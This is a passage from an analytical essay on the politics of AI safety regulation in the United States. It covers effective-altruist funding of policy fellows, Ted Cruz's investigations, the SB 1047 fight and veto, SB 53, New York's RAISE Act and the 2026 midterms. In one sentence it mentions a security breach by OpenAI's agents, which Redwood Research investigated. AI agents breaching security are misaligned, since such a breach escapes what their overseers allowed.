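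Politico reported no case of a fellow changing a bill on a donor's instructions. But a foundation can still have influence by choosing which experts senators get for free. In autumn 2023 that influence reached both parties. Mitt Romney, a Republican, said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

### The NIST letter and Christiano's appointment

The first official complaint was bipartisan, a letter that six leaders of the House Science Committee sent on 14 December 2023 to NIST, the standards agency, about its new AI Safety Institute. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, lists three Republicans and three Democrats, including Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren. The six complained that NIST planned to award research grants without announcing a competition,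 and that outside groups in AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims".

Explaining the first complaint, a committee spokeswoman said NIST officials had told staff on 2 November that they intended to fund two outside groups, with no public notice. The claim that RAND was one of them is less well supported, because the letter named no recipient and Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* relied on two anonymous sources. The letter did cite a RAND report on biosecurity as an example of research that had not been peer reviewed. NIST replied that it had made no decisions and was exploring a competitive process. Five days after the letter, it asked outside experts for advice on testing AI models, but WIRED, in an article that AIPressRoom republished, could not tell whether the letter had prompted this.

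The lawmakers objected to how NIST chose its researchers and to the quality of the research. They accepted that the government should study AI safety, and Foushee's office described their message as a call for diligence. Their complaint would have applied to any secretive grantee, whatever its politics.

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported a revolt inside NIST over Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher with ties to EA, whom the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was expected to appoint to the institute. Two anonymous sources said that staff members and scientists had threatened to resign because they feared Christiano's beliefs would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that officials had rushed him through hiring. VentureBeat did not say whether either source worked at NIST, how many people had made the threat, or whether anyone had left. Divyansh Kaushik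 of the Federation of American Scientists called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on weapons risks that Biden's order required, but said he understood the scientists' apprehension.

Raimondo went ahead and named Christiano the institute's head of AI safety on 16 April, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). The dispute had begun among scientists, and the report mentions no Republican politician, but the dispute connected effective altruism with Biden's new testing body a few months before the party conventions.

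### Cruz's letters

Cruz turned these complaints into a case against the Democrats. In summer 2024 he wrote to four agencies about staff whom outside organisations paid under the 1970 act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* sets out his argument, which rested partly on hiring numbers. Biden's AI order contained more than 100 tasks, and agencies said they had completed all those due so far, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suspected that they had borrowed others. He named Moskovitz as "a leader of the 'Effective Altruism' movement" and concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside. That conclusion treats a philanthropist as a company. It had some basis because Moskovitz held a stake in Anthropic, although he had promised to put any profit back into philanthropy.

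On 13 September, less than eight weeks before the election, Cruz wrote to Matheny at RAND that the organization had played an "outsized role" in drafting Biden's order, especially its fourth section (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). This was largely true. Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped, and Politico had reported that RAND staff supplied substantial written drafts. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

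But Section 4 contains the reporting duties for dangerous models, and Cruz called it a plan "to control speech". He wrote of "woke AI 'safety' standards", linked RAND's AI work to its earlier disinformation research for the Department of Homeland Security, and said that leaders of the organisations involved were funding Kamala Harris's campaign. He also wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic. Cruz used the same grants to accuse the network's experts of caring about little besides bias and misinformation, which Raji and Venkatasubramanian had complained they cared too little about.

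His best-known letter went to the attorney general, Merrick Garland, on 21 November, after Trump had won. It concerned the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit that was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz argued that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who engage in political activities in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal, such as a foreign government or organisation.

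The letter, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), documents GovAI's political activity quite well. GovAI's own annual report recorded comments to federal agencies, an appearance at one of Schumer's forums and meetings with policymakers in Washington. The evidence that GovAI acted for someone else is weaker. Cruz pointed to its British leadership and its research with the British institute, but cited no instruction or payment from the British government. He also blurred the law's two roles, calling GovAI a principal and then saying that it should register as an agent. He based his claim that it "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" on its listing unemployment and inequality among AI's risks.

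The letter asked for registration records and correspondence by 12 December to help Cruz's own investigation, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* described it as a request for the Justice Department to investigate. GovAI told reporters that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. The Justice Department did not immediately say whether it would respond, and the Biden administration had two months left in office.

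Cruz did not mention effective altruism or Open Philanthropy in the letter to Garland. The following year, as committee chairman, he investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, which he accused of using federal grants to promote left-wing AI laws in the states. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* called it a "woke AI nonprofit". He could evidently make much the same case against a group whether or not he mentioned EA money.

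### Why Trump's allies singled out safety advocates

By late 2025, White House advisers had taken up the charge from Congress. In October Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, argued that the EA and safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry about losing influence, according to Fortune. The next month David Sacks wrote that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He called the groups that favour strict AI rules a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) traced his argument to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of these groups and found that much of their money came from a few donors, including Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

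Weiss-Blatt's map is evidence of who funded the groups. To show that the groups had manufactured public distrust, Sacks would have needed some sign that public opinion shifted in response to their spending, or that many people had heard of them. The AI issues that mattered most politically at the time were jobs and child safety, and neither was the movement's main concern.

Anton Leicht, a policy analyst who wanted safety advocates and the tech right to strike a deal, found it odd that Sacks attacked safety advocates more than people who worried about jobs. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht wrote that safety advocates were perhaps the most pro-technology of the tech right's opponents, while people who worried about jobs were much more hostile to AI. He partly blamed Silicon Valley feuds and the safety movement's own "hasty political alignments". But he thought observers had underrated another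 reason, that "there are no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators". He argued that powerful Republican lawmakers would have turned on Sacks if Sacks had dismissed fears about jobs or children's mental health as scornfully.

Leicht did not have testimony from Sacks or his colleagues, so his explanation remains an inference. He also overstated the movement's isolation a little, since safety advocates liked a bill Josh Hawley was sponsoring to evaluate advanced AI. Still, his account explains why White House officials attacked grant recipients more than critics with far more voters behind them. The grants do not explain this, since donors had supported research on AI risk for years.

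In 2026 officials began to use "effective altruism" in disputes unrelated to grants. In February Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused Anthropic of hiding behind the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric". The company had refused to let the military use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). Scribner notes that many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to EA, though neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. In September, after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for slower development, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. But the same week, FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reported that Republicans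 as well as Democrats in the House had asked their leaders to act on AI dangers.

Conservative journalists kept looking into the money. The most informative report, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), used government records to show that Matheny, while working in Biden's White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, the centre Matheny had founded. Buchanan then helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged Trump to keep them. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan said that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same hiring law. The article conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. Many Republicans who worried about China also wanted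 the chip limits.

Other reports made broader claims. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, challenged the independence of organisations that warn about AI. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) continued the attacks from the left with *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, which argued in The New Republic that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced effective altruism because it justified their hoarding of wealth.

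### Safety groups with other backers

Some safety advocates sought Republican allies early. In March 2024 Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, started a super PAC called Americans for AI Safety with Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant who had worked with the early Tea Party movement. When VentureBeat asked Beall whether he would seek money from EA organisations, he said he wanted the biggest possible coalition and expected "a diverse group of funders", without naming any. Steinhauser's background helped counter the charge that AI safety was a left-wing cause, but the group's funding was still open to question.

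Beall had just left Gladstone AI, a consulting firm whose experience suggests that different funding might not have helped. The State Department had paid Gladstone $250,000 for a report on the dangers of advanced AI, and the firm said it had taken no outside money. Weiss-Blatt still criticised the report, objecting to one author's past interest in the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that destroys humanity while pursuing a trivial goal.

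Steinhauser later became head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit. In October 2025 he told TechCrunch, for its article *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, that Sacks was worried because the safety movement was growing and people wanted to hold the companies accountable. A conservative could now speak for AI safety without defending EA, though one spokesman is much less than the bloc of voters or senators that, by Leicht's account, would have made an attack politically risky.

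The older network remained active. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity that year to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. In July 2026, Horizon was recruiting for its 2027 fellowship, which still offered places in Congress and federal agencies (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Fellowship 2027 for Emerging Tech Experts (Funded)*). But safety groups may find it harder to separate themselves from the industry in future, because a watchdog has a conflict of interest if its donors grow richer when AI companies do, even if the funder changes its name. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which had investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, ran on a $36 million Coefficient grant, and that the next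 wave of such money depended on AI companies selling shares to the public.

### Cause or justification

The order of events suggests that the funding did not start the Republican turn against safety rules. Marc Andreessen published his case against them four months before Politico's investigation. In December 2023, Trump attacked Biden's order as censorship, and the party platform's two sentences on AI did not mention donors or EA. Rounds and Young had accepted Horizon fellows, and three House Republicans had signed a letter asking for better safety research. Cruz began to use the funding as a partisan argument in mid-2024, when he already opposed the order as a threat to free speech.

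His treatment of GovAI and the Future of Privacy Forum, and Weiss-Blatt's treatment of Gladstone, also suggest that cleaner funding would not have satisfied the critics. In most of these cases, the critics already held their position and used the grants to add names and dollar amounts to it.

The funding probably had an indirect effect. Because so much of it came from one Democratic donor and a mostly left-leaning movement, safety groups had few Republican allies when the attacks came. Krishnan exaggerated when he complained that they had allied themselves with the left, since Republican offices also took their fellows, but his complaint had some basis. A Republican politician would have taken little political risk by working with these groups in 2022, but by 2026 could expect the Defense Department to call their philosophy un-American.

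The funding links justify less than Republicans claimed. A senator's constituents have good reason to want to know who pays the adviser drafting an AI bill, and Alstott's request to keep his licensing plan off the internet was a poor way to win trust. Both points support disclosure, which Skaggs had asked for in 2023, but they do not show that the order's tests for weapons risks were unnecessary or that the people who proposed them wanted to control speech.

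## Democratic messaging and the split over safety rules

In 2024, Ted Cruz described AI safety as a Democratic plan to control speech. He could point to Kamala Harris, who had counted bias and disinformation as matters of AI safety in the Biden administration's best-known speech on the subject. But she and her party said little about AI during the campaign, and the year's hardest fight over rules for dangerous models took place in California, mostly between Democrats.

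### Harris's definition of AI safety

Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his AI order and a day before she joined a British summit on AI safety. Harris (2023) began with what people often called the "existential threats of AI", meaning cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and biological weapons that could endanger millions. She said these demanded global action. She then turned to people AI was already harming. When a faulty algorithm throws an older man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy flooded with disinformation.

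Harris concluded that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and institutions. Researchers normally use "existential" only for dangers to human survival. Harris gave that meaning first, but her point was that government also has a duty to people suffering now. That is a reasonable view about priorities, but it is less useful for deciding how to test a model, because checking facial recognition for racial bias will not show whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen.

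Vice President Harris's speech made it easier to believe the Republican charge that "safety" meant policing speech, because she named disinformation as one of the subjects of AI safety. The speech probably did not start the charge, though. In accounts of the Iowa rally a month later, Trump attacked Mayorkas, not Harris. Josh Hawley's framework with Blumenthal had also been broad, so a broad definition of safety did not by itself drive Republicans away.

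### A minor theme of the 2024 campaign

The Democratic platform was mostly a record of Biden's presidency. The 92-page text mentioned him 287 times, and the party had settled it five days before he withdrew from the race on 21 July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Kamala Harris fits with a Democratic platform* (2024). Democrats approved the platform on 19 August without rewriting it for Harris.

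The Democratic platform had seven paragraphs about AI, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024). Democrats wrote of AI's "promise and peril", pledged to give workers a voice in how employers use it, and took credit for NIST's standards for testing powerful models before release. They proposed to fund the AI Safety Institute's work on "evaluating dangerous capabilities". They also worried that AI could "clone voices, commit fraud, institutionalize bias", in a passage quoted by ML Strategies. The platform therefore covered the same mix of dangers as Harris had, but in milder language.

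The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding rules, liked the party's language but not its policies. It thought that, apart from a ban on voice impersonation, the party was relying on guidelines that companies could ignore, an approach nobody would accept for food poisoning or aircraft. The criticism was fair, and some Democrats already wanted more. Richard Blumenthal, Amy Klobuchar and two other Democratic senators had accepted the need for mandatory outside evaluations. Tech Policy Press judged that technology was not a major priority of the platform, and that its most significant passages on the subject were about children online and data privacy.

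Harris said even less about AI risk in her own campaign. In her convention speech she promised to lead the world "on space and artificial intelligence" and to make sure that "America, not China, wins the competition for the 21st century". GZERO Media's *What do Democrats want for AI?* found little else about technology at the convention, and noted that Trump did not mention AI in his acceptance speech. In their debate on 10 September, Harris again spoke of winning an AI race.

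On 22 September Harris told donors in New York that she would encourage "innovative technologies like AI and digital assets" (chiefly cryptocurrencies) while protecting consumers and investors. This offered some reassurance on the two industries that technology investors most often accused Biden of mistreating. Ten months earlier, in London, she had warned that some companies would put profit before public safety unless governments regulated them. But she had also rejected the "false choice" between protecting people and advancing innovation, so her new message was more a change of emphasis than a reversal.

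A few Democrats talked plainly about catastrophe. Chuck Schumer asked at a Senate forum in December 2023 whether AI could help someone create a deadly pathogen. Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman who was studying AI at university, told Time that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore. Neither was running for president, and Beyer praised Harris for balancing competitiveness with guardrails.

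Democrats did not make AI risk a campaign issue in 2024. Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024), published the day before the election, found that the candidates disagreed about the government's role in setting standards but agreed on the need for American technological supremacy. The party platforms showed that Republicans would repeal Biden's order and Democrats would keep it, but in her speeches Harris talked about AI mainly in terms of beating China.

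### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters in California, so a law there could work almost like a national one. Wiener wanted to prevent what the bill called "critical harm". The final text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined this as any of the following, if a model caused it or materially helped to cause it:

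- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable gravity.

Information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not count, so a developer would not have been responsible for a chatbot that repeated a chemistry textbook.

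The bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety protocol describing the tests it would run and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish it with trade secrets removed. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, they also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to California's attorney general, who could sue. The bill gave legal protection to employees who reported dangers to the state.

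Adapting an existing model raised a harder problem. Developers often take a finished model and train it further on new data, which is called fine-tuning. Under the bill, responsibility passed to the company doing the fine-tuning only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. At the rough 2024 prices that put the cost of 10^26 operations near $140 million, the first condition was the stricter one:

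0.3 × $140 million = $42 million.

Hardly any startup would have crossed that threshold. But below it, the original developer would have kept some responsibility for altered copies of its model, so companies that release model weights objected strongly.

Wiener changed the bill repeatedly. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists amended versions from 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The August amendments addressed several of Anthropic's criticisms. They dropped a planned agency, the Frontier Model Division, though a smaller Board of Frontier Models remained. They also removed criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety, replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" with one to take "reasonable care", and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm had occurred.

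These concessions did not satisfy the bill's firmest opponents. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), an industry-led coalition accepted that supporters had made the amendments in good faith but said the bill still regulated "model development instead of misuse". On this view, the law should punish the person who uses a model to attack a power station, as it punishes someone who uses a car as a weapon. The comparison suits most crimes, but it is weaker for mass casualties, which punishment cannot undo, and it fails when the model acts without anyone's instructions.

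### The Democrats who fought the bill

Supporters of Wiener's bill, SB 1047, included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and, late in August, Elon Musk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opens with a statement by current and former employees of leading AI companies, who warned of dangers ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's political arm was one of the bill's official sponsors, which tied the bill to the network Open Philanthropy had funded.

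The most prominent politicians opposing the bill were also Democrats. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August in a letter released by the committee's Democrats. She argued that standard tests for whether a model could cause critical harm did not exist yet, so the bill made companies liable under guidance that nobody had written. She also thought it was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" while neglecting misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs.

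Lofgren and Cruz both played down catastrophic risk as hypothetical that summer, but for nearly opposite reasons. Lofgren wanted officials to pay more attention to bias and misinformation, while Cruz regarded such concern as a pretext for censorship. Wiener replied to Lofgren that the companies building the most advanced models acknowledged the risks she doubted.

On 15 August, eight House Democrats from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They were Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa, according to House Science Committee Democrats. They admitted that it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on state legislation, but feared "unnecessary risks for California's economy", Government Technology reported. They also defended developers who publish their models, saying it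 was "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do" (Roll Call, 2024).

Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, joined them, calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful", according to TechCrunch's *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as ‘ill-informed’*. Politico suggested she had another motive, because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi told KQED that this "has nothing to do with elections". Colleagues with no such family interest gave the same reasons she did, so the suggested motive does not explain much.

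Local industry might explain more. KQED described Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi as Silicon Valley members whom the industry had rallied to its side. This explanation fits those three and Eshoo, whose districts contain many technology workers and companies, but it fits Correa of Orange County or Bera of Sacramento less well. Even with Pelosi, the opponents were only nine of California's about 40 House Democrats.

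### The votes and Newsom's veto

The state Senate first passed the bill 32–1 in May. Opposition had grown by late August, after a summer of lobbying. The Assembly passed the final version 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

In the legislature, the division partly followed party. All four sponsors were Democrats, and the bill cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee along party lines. But two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, were among the 48 Assembly members who voted yes, according to the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

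Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argued that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power instead of the danger they posed. Smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used the model for important decisions or with sensitive data. He worried about innovation too, noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

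He took care not to side with people who dismissed the danger. He wrote that he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that a state law might be necessary if Congress did nothing. In the previous month he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received, and the legislature did not attempt one.

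Newsom's reasons are not very consistent. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a law should cover more models, which would burden the startups that critics wanted to protect. Concern about innovation is a reason to cover fewer. His demand for rules based on evidence is easier to defend, because Lofgren was right that testing methods were immature. But a shutdown capability and protection against theft do not depend on such tests.

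Lofgren praised Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and said AI risk "should be handled at the federal level". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) then asked her, Pelosi and the other California members to lead on the parts of the bill they had said they liked. In *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, MacKenzie put whistleblower protection first. None of these members could deliver a federal law, because Republicans were about to take control of both chambers.

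The dispute shows that Democrats who accepted the need for AI rules could disagree sharply about rules meant to prevent catastrophe. Wiener supported the bill, Pelosi opposed it, and the Democratic governor vetoed it even though he agreed that the danger was real. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that AI safety had become a Democratic cause by autumn 2024. It is also poor evidence that the two parties agreed, because Democrats had large enough majorities in the California legislature to pass or kill the bill without Republicans, and most of the Republican votes cast were probably against it.

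SB 1047 is also a rough test of whether Harris's broad definition of safety put Republicans off. Wiener's bill focused on mass casualties and cyberattacks and barely addressed bias or misinformation. It still won very few Republican votes, and its narrower focus was part of why Lofgren, a Democrat, opposed it. The test is far from perfect, because California Republicans may have disliked regulation of any kind.

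### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of its leaders. The group recommended more openness from companies, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, that largely followed this advice. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to follow them. They must also report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It dropped SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement and yearly audits. But it still defines a frontier model by SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, even though Newsom had said that this kind of threshold could mislead the public. He therefore probably objected mainly to SB 1047's duties, or to the companies' reaction to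 them, and less to how it selected models.

New York followed a similar path. Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. As passed, it would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to remove the prohibition and model the act on SB 53. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, which is shorter than California's 15 days.

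In both states, Democratic legislators passed strict rules and a Democratic governor obtained weaker ones. Those weaker rules still went further than anything Congress had passed. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts and one of her party's leading voices on AI, cited the California law as proof that America can regulate AI without losing its lead, since many of the top AI companies have stayed in the state (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). Her evidence covers less than a year under a law that mostly requires companies to publish and report information, so it cannot show how they would react to something like SB 1047.

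State rules have since become stricter again. Trahan says Illinois passed the first law requiring annual independent safety audits of the leading AI companies, a requirement that SB 53 had dropped. California will soon certify outside evaluators, and Hochul wants to build on the RAISE Act.

### Populists and the party leadership

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, took a different approach from these bills. In December 2025 he called for a national moratorium on new data centres. He spoke mostly about jobs, electricity bills and the power of the billionaires who own the technology, although he also asked whether superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. Sanders wanted to slow the whole industry, whereas Wiener had tried to regulate a few models while leaving the industry free to grow, and Sanders's case did not depend on people believing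 that AI could cause human extinction.

Most Democrats who took up AI in 2026 made an economic argument, usually a milder one than his. Abigail Spanberger had won the governorship of Virginia in 2025 by saying that data centres should "pay their fair share" for electricity, and Hochul made a similar promise in her campaign, according to GZERO Media. The outlet saw no coherent Democratic strategy on AI at the time. As late as September, *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) reported that party leaders were reluctant to take up public anger at technology companies, though they were partly willing to do so over data centres.

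Politicians considering a run for president were less reluctant. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, reported an analysis of nearly 30,000 posts on X from accounts linked to 21 possible Democratic candidates, and 3,868 press releases. Between January and mid-October, mentions of technology nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the releases, where only jobs and the economy came up more often. Newsom and Harris were among those who said more about AI. The analysis was commissioned by Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation and had reason to welcome the result. It counted mentions of all technology, and the releases dealt most often with data centres and phone bans in schools, so it does not show that these politicians had begun to warn about AI catastrophe.

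Activists tried to push candidates further. In October the group Guardrails Action threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who would not commit to safety rules, according to Gold's *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (2026). Another group, Tomorrow Together, spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who favoured more regulation. Its co-founder Rob Flaherty had been a deputy manager of Harris's 2024 campaign, which had barely mentioned AI. He said in ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) that AI was a "jump ball" at the start of the election cycle because voters did not know whom to trust. He thought Trump's opposition to regulation had since given Democrats the lead. If he is right, AI was still not clearly a Democratic issue in early 2026, well over a year after the presidential election.

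### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Trahan concluded that candidates who promised rules on AI had won, and pointed out that voters had chosen limits in all but one of more than 40 local measures on data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. But Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises an article by the technology journalist Casey Newton, also lists high prices, a conflict with Iran and corruption among the reasons voters punished Republicans. The local votes are good evidence of hostility to data centres but much weaker evidence of demand for safety tests on frontier models. Newton also noted that companies can move a data centre to another state or country.

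The new Democratic majority's plans reflect its factions. According to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, Schumer named protection from higher energy costs as a priority. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted AI executives to testify under oath. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, had campaigned for an independent agency with power to police AI companies. Lofgren, who hoped to chair the Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation".

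Her remarks in November were consistent with her 2024 letter, but she was paying more attention to dangerous models. In October she and other senior House Democrats asked five companies to describe their security and to report cases in which their AI had acted in ways its designers did not intend. The second request was similar to the incident reporting that SB 1047 would have required.

Trahan went furthest on AI risk. In summer 2026 she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which set safety and transparency requirements for advanced AI. After the election she announced a stronger version. It would place independent evaluators inside the largest companies, require reports of near misses, and let the government order a company to pause a model if the company failed to control catastrophic risks. That last power goes beyond anything in SB 53 or the Biden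 AI order, and beyond most of SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Pelosi and Lofgren thought too strict.

It is uncertain whether Democrats will stay united behind such a bill. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, warned that both parties had long given in to the technology industry, which was already courting the winners. Janet Haven directs Data & Society, a research institute that wants stronger public control of technology. In 2024, arguments about innovation and the local economy persuaded some of the most senior Democrats, several of whom will still be in Congress or running for higher office.

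Trump's veto is the more immediate obstacle. He has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer nevertheless predicted that a bill on frontier models would pass in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it. If he vetoes it, an override needs two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators when everyone votes. Trahan would then need many Republicans besides Obernolte. Those votes may be harder to win because Democratic strategists now present AI rules as their party's advantage over Republicans, as seems to have happened with climate change.

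## Conservatives who opposed AI deregulation

Trahan would need Republican votes, and some could come from the populist right, conservatives who distrust large technology companies and want limits on AI. They include Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, a podcast host and former chief strategist to Trump. In July 2025 they helped defeat the state-law moratorium, a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. They have found it much harder to pass safety rules of their own, partly because they object to AI for different reasons and partly because the White House has worked against them.

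### Children, jobs and state powers

Harm to children was the easiest argument for conservatives to make because it didn't depend on predicting what AI might become. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former teacher, thought the moratorium would undo a child-protection law that her legislature had just passed. She told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that it was important not to "beta-test on our kids". She also wanted Texas to keep its "light touch" on regulation, so she was seeking an exception to deregulation rather than an end to it. In September 2025 Matthew Raine told US senators that a chatbot had encouraged his 16-year-old son, Adam, to take his own life. He and his wife, Maria, had sued OpenAI the month before.

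Bannon spoke up for workers, saying in a 2026 podcast episode called "Stopping the AI Oligarchs From Stealing Humanity" that Silicon Valley did "not care about the little guy". In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) reports that Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, said Trump needed to listen to workers, religious Americans and the child-safety movement. Toscano blamed the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on David Sacks, whom he considered "a representative of Big Tech".

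Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, objected to the moratorium as "a violation of state rights". In November 2025 she wrote that states must keep the right to make laws on AI "and anything else for the benefit of their state". Her argument was about who should make the rules, so it would apply to any federal safety law that overrode state laws, whether strict or weak. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other governors took a similar position in a letter to congressional leaders. They endorsed Trump's vision of "American AI dominance" but refused to give up "states' powers to protect our citizens".

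Most of these complaints reflected a distrust of Big Tech. At a rally-like assembly in Washington in September 2026, Bannon said Americans were "not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). JD Vance and Ted Cruz had used the same distrust to argue against AI rules, saying the largest companies would write them. Bannon and Hawley thought the companies would do more harm without rules.

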